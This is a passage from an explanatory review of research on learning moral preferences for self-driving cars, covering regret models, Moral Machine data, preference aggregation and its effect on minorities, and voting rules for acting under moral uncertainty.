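Suppose a crash scores −100 and a scrape −1. The first clip starts in safety, where the best possible total is 0, and ends where the best possible total is −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts where a scrape is the best available result, and the car achieves it, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the second clip, and most people probably would.

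When Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simulated grid world, the regret model predicted them better than the standard model did and led to policies that matched them better. The two models are equivalent when both options start from the same situation, have outcomes that don't depend on chance, and continue until the episode ends. Moral Machine dilemmas meet those conditions, so the choice of model doesn't matter for the existing responses. It would matter if researchers tried to improve on those responses by showing people clips of ordinary driving.

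The regret model assumes that respondents recognise good driving, but many will not recognise it in an unusual skid. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than how it happened to turn out. A survey that shows a reckless overtaking manoeuvre ending safely should therefore state how likely a crash was, or some respondents will favour the manoeuvre because it ended safely.

### What a sum of features misses

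Even with the right scale and zero point, a score that adds up listed features can misjudge particular combinations. Agrawal and colleagues searched for such combinations by comparing an additive model with a neural network. The network received the number of each kind of character on each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. It had more than three thousand adjustable parameters, compared with the additive model's 22, so it could learn that a feature matters more alongside some features than others.

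Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the additive model disagreed with the network, which had learned from many similar cases at once. They compared the additive model with the network rather than directly with the data because the model's largest disagreements with the data often reflect errors. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% made the equivalent choice, so the 99.4% figure is almost certainly a fault in the data.

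The biggest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one such dilemma with 2,541 answers, 30% chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27% and the additive model 70%. The additive model's penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the extra weight it gave a person over an animal. A car that followed the additive model's scores would kill a jaywalker to spare a pet, although most respondents chose to spare the person.

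When Agrawal and colleagues added a rule favouring humans over animals and five similar rules for contrasts such as young against old, agreement on held-out data rose only from 75.6% to 76.0%. A model can therefore have respectable overall accuracy while getting a whole class of decisions backwards.

Later rounds of the search found subtler effects, and the researchers tested three of them in preregistered experiments with 2,086 recruited participants. One effect involved children. In an additive model, adding the same woman to both sides of a dilemma changes nothing, because her weight cancels out. This held for Moral Machine visitors when a girl was crossing legally, but when she was crossing illegally, adding a woman to both sides made them less willing to save the girl's group. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the rules but not the adult beside her.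 In their experiment, three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they expected no difference showed none.

In another experiment, the crossings had no signal. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, respondents treated the crossing as roughly halfway between legal and illegal. When it was heading for a man or a large person, they treated the crossing almost as if it were illegal. A single weight for legality cannot represent this, because the effect of a missing signal depends on who is crossing.

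The remaining effect shows why a model that predicts choices better does not always make a better reward. The rule favouring humans over animals made the model worse at predicting choices between criminals and animals, so the researchers added an exception for criminals. In the follow-up experiment, respondents saved a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man over a dog. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanisation. They were right to include the exception in a psychological model, but an engineer who added every interaction that improved prediction would build the same attitude into a car.

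Finding interactions also takes a lot of data. The Moral Machine's basic features allow more than 11,000 three-way combinations, and on small samples the neural network predicted choices less accurately than the simple models. A project with only a few hundred scenarios, like Mbrice and colleagues', has little chance of finding interactions on its own.

This data can't show how much something matters if the survey left it out, however much of it is collected. The model of Noothigattu and colleagues has 23 features, which describe only who the victims are, how many there are and whether they are crossing legally. It omits the car's speed, the severity of an injury and the chance that someone survives. A neural network trained on the same answers has the same gaps, so its close match with the additive model of Agrawal and colleagues is not evidence that the list of features is complete. Rafiee's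 survey suggests that the list is incomplete, since respondents preferred an injury to a death when they had that option.

### Learning from similarity

An agent can estimate the value of a new action from its similarity to actions that people have already judged, rather than from a list of features. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether this works better when the agent measures similarity much as people do.

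The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 everyday actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 for very bad to 100 for very good. The reward for an action was its average rating plus a little random noise. Other participants rated how similar the actions were to one another, and the researchers also obtained similarity scores from 20 language models. To measure how human-like each model's scores were, they correlated them with the human scores. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

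The agents faced a bandit problem, a form of reinforcement learning in which each choice brings a reward but doesn't affect the situations that follow. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose from ten actions and learned from the reward. It applied what it learned to other actions in proportion to their similarity, so a low reward for stealing would also lower the reward it expected for not paying the driver. Each agent learned on 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further learning.

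Agents with more human-like similarity scores did better on the unfamiliar actions. Across the language models, human-likeness correlated with average reward at 0.63 on these actions and 0.36 during learning. A control experiment compared human similarity judgements with the length of each description, a deliberately irrelevant measure. The table counts an action as bad if its rating was below 50.

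| Similarity measure | Average rating while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of description | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |

When Wynn and colleagues instead rewarded agents for choosing long descriptions, similarity in length worked better during learning. Human-like representations therefore seem to help with human values in particular and not with every task. The control is a weak comparison, though, because nobody would expect a sentence's length to predict its morality.

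Contrary to the other results, agents with more human-like similarity scores made slightly more bad choices during learning, with a correlation of 0.14. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents chose actions rated just under 50 more often but actions rated near 0 far less often. Counting bad choices treats a rating of 49 the same as a rating of 0, so the improvement showed up in the average reward but not in the count.

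The experiment may also be too easy for newer systems. When nine chat models chose actions directly from the descriptions and past rewards, even the worst averaged fewer than three immoral choices per run. All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and none of the actions involved driving.

Ratings avoid some of the problems with pairwise choices because they have a midpoint and give some indication of how far apart two options are. But people fit the scale to the cases in front of them. If stealing a quarter gets a rating near the bottom, there is little room below it for killing someone. A scale for driving would have to include both a scratched bumper and several deaths, and raters would have to space them so that the car correctly weighed the risk of one against the risk of the other.

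## What happens when people who disagree are averaged into one set of preferences?

A car can follow only one policy at a time, so even if researchers measured everyone's views on a sound scale, someone would still have to combine the scores of people who disagree. Noothigattu and colleagues did this by averaging in the system they built on Moral Machine data. Other researchers have since worked out how averaging affects minorities and proposed replacements, all of which have drawbacks.

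### A voting system in four steps

The system works as follows:

1. Collect pairwise comparisons. The researchers used 18,254,285 of them from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each.
2. Fit a separate model to each voter, with a weight for each of the system's 23 features.
3. Average the weights across all voters. If three voters' weights for legal crossing were 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the average would be 0.1.
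4. When a dilemma arises, score each option with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

The averaging happens in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.

The second step has only 14 answers from each voter, and many different sets of weights will usually reproduce all of them. As with unanimous answers to a single question, the size of the fitted weights then depends partly on where the fitting stops, and voters with larger weights have more influence on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few to model individuals accurately, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out in the later steps. This is plausible for random errors but not for errors that most voters share, such as those caused by a survey with no option to treat people equally.

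### Why every voting rule picks the same winner

The rule used to combine people's rankings can change what an agent does. Suppose a car has three options, A, B and C. 40% of voters rank them A, B, C, 35% rank them C, B, A, and 25% rank them B, C, A. If the option with the most first places wins, the car does A. Borda count, another common rule, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. B then averages 1.25 points per voter, C 0.95 and A 0.80, so the car does B.

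In the voting-based system, the top-scoring option wins under every common voting rule, by the theorem mentioned in the first section, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the result. The averaged model adds the same amount of random noise to every option's score. If A has a higher score than B before the noise, any ranking that places A above B is therefore at least as probable as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues call this swap-dominance, and B would not beat A under any reasonable voting rule when it holds.

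But the same property means the option most often ranked first can't also be the one most often ranked last. In the example, A is both, with 40% of the first places and 60% of the last places, so no single model of this kind can describe those voters. The rules agree on a winner only because step 3 replaced the opposed groups with one average voter and some noise.

In another example, from Noothigattu and colleagues themselves, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Borda count picks x. If u and v become unavailable, it picks y, although no voter has changed their mind and neither u nor v was going to win. The averaged model rules out such reversals under Borda count, which the researchers count as an advantage. A car that switched between x and y for no apparent reason would be hard to defend, but averaging prevents the switch by leaving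 out the disagreement that causes it, without making the voters any less divided.

The researchers suggest that a mixture of several models might be more accurate than a single average. A mixture could represent opposed groups separately, but the theorem would no longer apply, so someone would have to choose a voting rule and justify it.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues report that their system is 98.2% accurate with two options, falling to 95.1% with ten. They tested it on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing the results from the averaged weights with those from drawing voters at random, ranking the options with each voter's fitted model, and applying Borda count to the rankings. The figures therefore measure how much averaging changes the result. They don't measure agreement with a vote by the actual 1.3 million people because, as the researchers say, nobody knows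 how that vote would turn out.

With two options, Borda count is the same as majority vote, so a 98.2% match means that the averaged weights went against the majority of generated votes in fewer than 2% of dilemmas. This is a good result for people who want majority rule, but not for those who hoped averaging would produce compromises.

To test the learning step, the researchers simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models led to the right collective choice among five options 84.3% of the time. With 100 comparisons per voter, this rose to 92.4%. Doubling the number of features reduced these figures to 74.6% and 88.2%, while doubling the number of voters instead raised the 84.3% figure to 89.3%. Moral Machine voters have more features and fewer comparisons than the simulated ones, but there are vastly more of them,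 so the simulations don't show how accurate the real models are. The simulated voters' weights also all scatter around one shared centre, so the test doesn't cover opposed groups, where averaging is most likely to go wrong.

Some of these problems shrink when the voters are few and well informed. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a later project in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff helped a Pittsburgh charity decide where to send donated food. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences predicted about 90% of their choices. Getting 100 careful answers from each member of the public is much harder.

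### How much influence a minority keeps

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies what averaging does to a minority. It models a population of two groups, each with one preference vector that all its members share. Every vector has length 1, and only its direction matters, because doubling every weight leaves every choice the same. The share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree is the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees, so they always agree if the vectors point the same way and never agree if they point in opposite directions.

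The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. In the dilemmas where the groups disagree,

minority's share of wins = angle between the averaged and majority arrows / angle between the two groups' arrows

Suppose 70% of people care only about how many lives are saved and 30% care only about who is crossing legally. Their arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), at 90 degrees to each other. The average is (0.7, 0.3), which is about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 23/90, or about 26%, of the contested dilemmas. The same calculation for other angles gives:

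| Angle between groups | Dilemmas on which they agree | Contested dilemmas won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The minority makes up 30% of the population but always wins less than 30% of disagreements, and it wins the smallest share when the two groups' preferences differ most. At 150 degrees, the minority's preference vector points mostly against the majority's, so including it shortens the average vector but barely changes its direction.

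Whether this is unfair depends on the comparison. The minority would lose every dilemma under majority voting, so averaging honestly reported preferences treats it better. Averaging falls short only of proportionality, the standard that Feffer and colleagues apply.

The result also depends on both arrows having the same length. People who answer more consistently get larger fitted weights, and so longer arrows, which means a group could gain or lose influence depending on how carefully its members answer. If the minority's arrow in the 90-degree example were twice as long, the average would point along (0.7, 0.6) and the minority would win about 45% of contested dilemmas.

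Feffer and colleagues also assume that dilemmas are equally likely to pull in every direction. Real dilemmas are less evenly spread, and a minority that cares about legality will do better or worse depending on how often legality is at stake. The researchers present the two uniform groups as a simplification and argue that the problems would remain with more varied groups. The effect may be small on Moral Machine data, because the minority's share is nearly proportional when the arrows are close together, and an experiment described below suggests that countries' preferences are close on most dilemmas.

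### Exaggerating to move the average

So far, both groups have reported their preferences honestly, but Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can do better by lying. In the 90-degree example, suppose the majority claims to dislike people who cross legally and reports the weights (0.90, −0.43). The average of the second weight is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero. The averaged arrow now points where the majority wanted it, so the minority wins none of the cases where the two groups disagree.

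The minority can exaggerate too, but the majority can always cancel this out. If the two groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every contested dilemma. An equilibrium exists only if the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart for a 30% minority, or less than about 125 degrees apart for a 45% minority.

This is little reason to doubt the existing Moral Machine answers, since visitors clicked on pictures and had no averaged vector to react to. A government survey that announced how it would set the rules for cars would be more vulnerable. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group wouldn't need to coordinate, as long as they knew the group sizes and the direction of the average. But each person in a survey of millions has almost no effect on the result, so individuals have little to gain from working out the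 best lie. Campaigns that tell supporters how to answer seem a more realistic danger.

### Differences that nobody recorded

When a project fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers, the fitting procedure combines their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this case, using the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't among the model's inputs. Examples include the identity of the person answering and the goal they were told to judge by.

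A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons from people who disagree provably ranks the options by Borda count, which here means how often people prefer an option to the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited answers, evenly sampled pairs, and a model that can give any option any score. Models that score an option by adding up its features don't meet the last condition, so the result is only a guide for them.

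Borda count makes the reward depend on which comparisons the survey includes. In the earlier example, voters split evenly between the rankings x, u, v, y, w and y, w, x, u, v. A model fitted to comparisons among all five options would score x highest, but one fitted only to comparisons among w, x and y would score y highest. An engineer could therefore change what the car does by adding two options to the survey, even if nobody's opinion changed.

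Pooling also hides how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than grants for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students badly.

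Something similar could happen with driving. Suppose a way of driving benefits 80% of people by 1 point each and harms the other 20%, who are less mobile, by 10 points each. The average effect is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the population as a whole is worse off. But 80% of people will choose it in a comparison, and the pooled model will score it ln 4, or about 1.4, above the alternative. Averaging would protect this minority if researchers could measure how much each person gains or loses, but pairwise choices don't contain that information.

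Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each option. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded divides the raters. In a test on chatbot data, some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which raters had judged which quality. When prompts were designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, penalising responses with a wide range also made the model much less likely to prefer harmful ones.

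In a driving project, the same method could flag dilemmas that split people. It wouldn't identify who is on each side, and the designers would still have to decide what the car should do in those cases.

### Better models of individuals

Any method that keeps people separate needs a usable model of each person. Kim and colleagues make up for the shortage of answers from each person by assuming that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, vary around a shared average. The model also learns which weights tend to go together, so it can predict that someone who strongly favours babies will probably favour pregnant women too, even if none of that person's dilemmas included a pregnant woman.

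Each person had judged thirteen dilemmas. The model was fitted to eight of their answers and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved steadily as the groups grew from 4 to 128 people. A model that treated each person in isolation did not improve, because it learned nothing from the others.

When someone has given only eight answers, the model fills the gaps with what is typical of their group, so a person with rare views will look more ordinary than they are. Whoever builds the model must also choose the groups, and grouping by country may be wrong if people differ more by religion or age. Kim and colleagues leave open how to combine the models afterwards.

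In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) instead collect more information from each person. A language model shows someone a few examples, asks for comments, guesses which features the person is relying on, and suggests others to consider. A language model then reads the whole conversation and judges new cases on that person's behalf.

They tried this with nine people on Moral Machine dilemmas. In a separate study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples in a small grid world behaved respectfully. The table compares the resulting models' accuracy with that of small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person. The figures for the apple study are balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

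| Model | Driving dilemmas | Respectful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 65% | 68% |
| Same examples and comments, no dialogue | 53% | 59% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 79% | 59% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 77% | 48% |

People disagreed more about respect than about driving. On the respect dilemmas, a model trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than guessing, although it had 21 times as much data as each individual network. Pooling barely reduced performance on the driving dilemmas. All nine participants came from one university and were between 18 and 33, so they may have agreed with each other more than the public would.

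The dialogue helped in both studies, but on driving dilemmas it did worse than plain labels. It took about 18 minutes per person, while labelling 50 dilemmas took about 12, which suggests that 30 labels would take about seven. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a newer model might close the gap. Querying a language model for every reward during training would still be expensive. Blair and colleagues also leave combining individual models to future work.

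### Letting different people win at different times

If separate models exist, a car doesn't have to average them. Feffer and colleagues consider taking the median of each weight across the population, which is harder for one person to manipulate than the average. But with two uniform groups, the median is always the majority's weight. The minority then loses every contested dilemma, even when everyone reports their preferences honestly, which is worse for it than averaging.

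Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30% minority gets its way in 30% of contested dilemmas on average, and nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only if the car is going to follow it. However, the outcome ignores everyone else's preferences and depends on chance, so two identical accidents could end differently, which would be very hard to explain to the victims' families.

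Proportional rules spread influence over a series of decisions and rely less on luck. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study such rules in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. Under these rules, a group that makes up 30% of voters and whose members always agree should get its way in about 30% of decisions. Broadly, the rules give more influence to voters who have lost often.

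They tested these rules on Moral Machine data by fitting one model to each of 197 countries. In each of 100 rounds, every country voted for its favourite among 100 options. They had to select options that produced high disagreement, because countries usually had very similar preferences among options drawn at random. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country.

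The single model chose the same option as a simple vote, in which the most popular option wins each round, 84% of the time. The proportional rules matched either of them less often, but they spread success more evenly between countries and did better for countries near the bottom. Training on equal numbers of answers from each country therefore did not give countries equal influence over the decisions.

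The experiment gave each country one vote whatever its population, so a person in a small country counted for far more than a person in a large one. Weighting countries by population would be just as much a moral choice. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule can be fully protected against strategic voting, and that the order in which decisions arrive can change the results. One of their rules requires the number of decisions in advance, and another requires everyone's preferences on every decision, so only the simplest rule could handle accidents as they happen.

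Proportional rules suit a committee that hires someone every year, where a group that loses this time can win next time. Fatal accidents don't balance out this way for the people in them. If a car kills a pedestrian under one rule, it doesn't help her that the car followed a different rule last month that would have spared her. The same rules could also divide decisions among moral theories instead of people, which the next section discusses.

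### Ruling options out

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines which options a society should permit at all. Voters report how much they like each option and whether they find it acceptable. An option can be ruled out if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately harms a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

To protect minorities, the researchers give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group of 30% can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and they all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the options to it. This rule alone allows options that hardly anyone supports, so the researchers also define a version in which vetoes are stronger against unpopular options. In that version, an option that a majority finds unacceptable always fails. Even if everyone outside the 30% group accepts an option,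 the group can block it by preferring only about 57% of the options to it.

One of their tests used preference vectors from 137 people who had judged driving dilemmas. The options were 100 policies, each a set of weights like those a car might use, and the researchers ran 60 versions of the test. In all 60, the basic veto rule permitted at least one policy that lacked majority support, but the stronger rule never did. Every version of the test contained at least one policy that all 137 people accepted. When the researchers added the requirement to drop clearly worse options, only unanimously accepted policies remained.

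That result is encouraging, but the researchers generated the acceptances themselves. In some versions, each voter accepted a fixed share of the policies that their own weights ranked highest. Real people might refuse every policy that weighs one life against another. Requiring majority acceptance alone also never failed the minority-protection test on this data, although it failed 37 of 60 tests on kidney allocation, so disagreement about these driving policies may have been too mild to show what the vetoes add.

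Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest. Their method produces a set of permitted policies, which may be empty or contain several, so something else still has to choose the one the car follows. An engineer could keep using averaging to make that choice and use the vetoes as a check, by adding the averaged weights to the list of options and seeing whether any group would block them.

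## Can vote shares serve as an agent's confidence in moral theories?

An engineer can write down several moral theories instead of combining people's preferences, and give each theory influence over the agent according to how likely it is to be right. The agent needs a credence in each theory, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and its credences must add up to 1. Thapa and colleagues take these numbers from Moral Machine votes. If 80% of visitors made the choice a theory recommends, their agent gets a credence of 0.8 in that theory.

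### Two theories and a switch

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built the framework behind this system in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* and tested it on versions of the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will hit one person instead.

Their agent divides its belief between two theories. Utilitarianism judges an act by its effect on everyone's well-being, and in their simplified version it just counts the people harmed. Deontology judges an act by moral rules, and their version counts only the harm that the agent causes by intervening. The scores are:

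| Theory | Switch, hitting 1 | Stay, hitting X |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each score by the agent's credence in that theory, add the results, and use the sum as an ordinary reward. If c is the credence in utilitarianism, the reward is −c − (1 − c) = −1 for switching and −cX for staying. The agent therefore switches when c is greater than 1/X. With five people on the track (X = 5), any credence in utilitarianism above 20% is enough.

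But the units are arbitrary. Deontology would rank the two actions the same way if switching scored −10 instead of −1, but the agent would then switch only if its credence in utilitarianism were more than 10/(X + 9), or 71% with five people on the track. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that no fact settles which version is correct, because utilitarian scores count people and deontological scores measure how far the agent caused the harm. They therefore looked for rules under which a theory's influence depends only on its credence.

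### Nash voting

Under Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network, which votes for or against each action. Every network starts an episode with the same budget of votes and learns to use it in the way that best serves its theory, given how the others vote. The agent multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total.

In a single dilemma, there is no benefit to saving votes, so both networks spend all their votes and the theory with the higher credence wins, whether two people are on the track or ten. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity. When they put two dilemmas in each episode and hid the size of the second, the networks learned to save votes for higher stakes, and the problem partly went away.

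Nash voting also fails to find compromises. In another version of the problem, the side track holds two people, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it:

| Theory | Push the man | Switch, hitting 2 | Stay, hitting X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, switching is nearly the best option under both theories. But apart from minor artefacts, the Nash agent only pushed the man or did nothing, because it took the action ranked highest by whichever theory had the higher credence.

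### Variance voting

Variance voting leaves no room for tactics because it computes the votes directly from the theories' scores:

total for an action = sum over theories of credence × (score − average score) / spread

Here, "score" means the total value expected under the theory from taking that action until the episode ends, and "average score" is the theory's average over the available actions. The spread is a standard deviation that measures how much the theory's scores typically differ between actions. Dividing by it cancels the units, as in Mbrice and colleagues' rescaling. In the experiments, the agent's choice under this rule depended on the number of people on the track, and the agent chose the compromise when the two credences were similar.

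The spread is an average over the situations the agent meets, so it depends on the training cases. Ecoffet and Lehman drew X evenly from 1 to 10. The table gives the credence in utilitarianism that an agent needs before it will switch when it faces a single choice between hitting one person and hitting X people. The last column shows what would change if X only went up to five in training, the largest group in the Moral Machine.

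| X | Weighted sum | Nash voting | Variance voting, trained on 1 to 10 | Variance voting, trained on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 84% | 70% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 72% | 54% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 63% | 43% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 57% | 37% |

With a 75% credence in utilitarianism and two people on the track, an agent trained on the wider range stays, while one trained on the narrower range switches. The choice of range would therefore determine who gets hit, even if an engineer made it for convenience.

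An option that no theory favours can also change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory favours it, but it greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores and so weakens utilitarianism's vote on everything else. With five people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to switch rises from 57% to 89% in the same simplified calculation. Deleting options that every theory rejects works in this example, but it would fail if a third theory with even a tiny credence favoured doomsday. A self-driving car can nearly always do something terrible, such as driving into a crowd on the pavement. Under variance voting, its choice between two ordinary manoeuvres could depend on whether the engineers had listed that option.

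Ecoffet and Lehman also considered drawing a theory at random at each step, but found this too dangerous. If following a theory would lead to catastrophe, a credence of just 0.1% would still give that theory a 63% chance of being drawn at least once in 1,000 steps.

### Decisions that take several steps

In another test, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push. Utilitarianism favours lying and then pushing, while both acts are wrong under deontology. Standard Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the best action will follow. With two theories, each theory's estimate is calculated as if that theory will choose the next action. The agent often lied because the utilitarian estimate included the benefit of the push, but deontology then won the next vote and the agent didn't push. Lying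 without pushing is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism.

Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by estimating each action's value from what the agent would actually do next. A car would face the same problem whenever it had to prepare for a manoeuvre, for example by changing lanes so that it could swerve later.

The experiments illustrate how the rules behave, but they are a weak test of reliability. Each result comes from a single training run in a small grid. Nash voting often failed to settle, and in those cases the researchers chose the plot they thought best showed the equilibrium.

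### Adding Moral Machine votes

Thapa and colleagues kept both voting rules and took the credences from human data. They extracted Moral Machine choices between one person and a group of two to five, and between two people and a group of three to five. They treated swerving to save the larger group as the utilitarian choice and staying in the lane as the deontological one. For each pair of group sizes, they fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model, used the result as the credence in utilitarianism, and gave the remainder to deontology.

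Their copy of the paper is undated, but its references include a web page they consulted on 25 August 2024. *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 conference paper by Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues from the same group, cites a 2024 paper by the same three authors, *Integrating Human Preferences for Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. It is listed there under a conference on security and privacy in cyber-physical systems and smart vehicles. The 2024 paper is probably the published version of the undated one, under a slightly different title.

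The votes set only the credences, and the scores for each outcome are hand-written. When switching kills one person and staying kills X, the scores match the table for the basic trolley problem. When switching kills two, it scores −2 under utilitarianism but still −1 under deontology, where the penalty is for the act of switching, however many people it kills. If c is the credence in utilitarianism, a plain weighted sum gives −2c − (1 − c) = −1 − c for switching and −cX for staying, so the agent switches when c is greater than 1/(X − 1). This threshold is 50% when X is three, 33% when X is four and 25% when X is five.

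With these scores, an agent that uses a plain weighted sum could go against most of the voters. In a choice between one person and five, it would switch even if only 21% of visitors had done so.

### What the agents did

Given the credences from human votes, the agents behaved as follows:

| Dilemma | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against X | Switched for every X from 2 to 5 | Switched for 3, 4 and 5, but stayed for 2 |
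| 2 against X | Switched for 4 and 5, but not reliably for 3 | Switched for 3, 4 and 5 |

Thapa and colleagues also ran Nash voting with two dilemmas per episode. For one person against X, the agent again switched every time.

They conclude that the agents' decisions align closely with human ones, but they don't report agreement on held-out data. Under Nash voting, some agreement is built in. In a single dilemma, the theory with more than half of the credence wins, so if the credence is a vote share, the agent makes the same choice as a simple majority vote.

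The variance agent didn't always follow the majority. In the choice between hitting one person and hitting two, the Nash agent switched, which implies that more than half of the voters had chosen to save the two. The variance agent stayed and hit them. The variance rule should produce this result if the credence in utilitarianism was below 84% and the researchers kept the original training range. They probably did, because they report that the variance agent always stayed once deontology's credence passed about 60%, and the same calculation gives 63% for a track with ten people.

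The results for two people against three are harder to explain. Nash voting should stay only if deontology has the higher credence, whereas variance voting should switch only if utilitarianism has at least 81%, again assuming the original range. The same votes can't meet both conditions, so at least one agent had probably not learned its rule properly. Another result suggests that the Nash agent had not. With two people on each track, staying and switching are equally good under utilitarianism, so any credence in deontology should make the agent stay. Thapa and colleagues report that the Nash agent leaned towards staying only when that credence passed about 20%.

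### A share of voters and a degree of belief

Thapa and colleagues argue that their method makes an agent's decisions easier to explain and replaces arbitrary credences with evidence. Anyone can check a vote share against the Moral Machine data, which they can't do for a designer's private opinion. Ecoffet and Lehman themselves suggest surveying stakeholders as one way to set credences.

However, Thapa and colleagues replace random credences that were never meant to guide a real decision. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents on random credences so that one agent could work with any values and designers could change the credences later without retraining. Beating random credences is therefore weak evidence that vote shares are the right ones.

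The Bradley-Terry model adds nothing here either. Each dilemma has only two options and gets a separate fit, so converting the model's scores back into a probability always gives the original vote share.

A share of people also differs from a degree of belief. An 80% share could come from a population in which 80% are certain of utilitarianism and 20% are certain of deontology, so nobody has a credence of 0.8. Or suppose everyone has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and decides by the weighted sum above. With three people on the track, a credence of 0.33 is enough to favour switching, so everyone switches. The method would then give the agent a credence of 1 in a theory that everyone thinks is probably false.

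People can also save the larger group without being utilitarians, and the clicks don't record anyone's reasons. Some may believe that each person has an equal claim to rescue, or that a driver has a duty to kill as few people as possible. Others may have noticed a child in the group. Someone who stays in the lane may distrust sudden swerves or may have clicked without much thought. A deontologist might even favour swerving if the person in the other lane was crossing illegally.

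The credence also changes from one dilemma to the next. If 70% of people swerve to save two and 85% swerve to save five (invented figures), the agent becomes more confident in utilitarianism because more people are on the track. But the number of people at risk is no evidence about which moral theory is true. The utilitarian score already includes that number as −X, so multiplying the score by a credence that also rises with X counts the number twice.

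Using one credence for every dilemma would avoid the double counting, but choices alone still couldn't reveal it. Let k be the penalty for switching under deontology. In the choice between one person and X, the agent switches when

X − 1 > k(1 − c)/c

A credence of 0.5 with k = 2 and a credence of 1/3 with k = 1 both give 2 on the right-hand side, so they predict the same choice for every X. Researchers therefore can't tell from the votes whether people believe strongly in a mild version of utilitarianism's rival or less strongly in a stricter one. They would have to ask people directly how plausible they find each theory, or fix the scale another way. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking experts to score outcomes under each theory, or inferring a common scale from what experts say an uncertain agent should do.

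### The group's other papers

In *Eclectic Ethical Decision Making For Autonomous Vehicles*, Jasti, Griffith and Rathore compute credences from the theories' own score tables rather than from votes. They use linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of constraints, and then combine the results with Dempster-Shafer theory, which merges uncertain evidence. But the severity of a theory's penalties is not evidence for or against the theory.

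Jasti and colleagues' agent always switched in the basic trolley problem, and under Nash voting it always pushed the large man when no guard protected him. They count this as better performance because it saves more people, which is utilitarianism's own standard. They acknowledge that the agents followed only one theory. In the doomsday problem, their Nash agents switched even when deontology had all the credence, although staying scores better under deontology, which again suggests faulty training.

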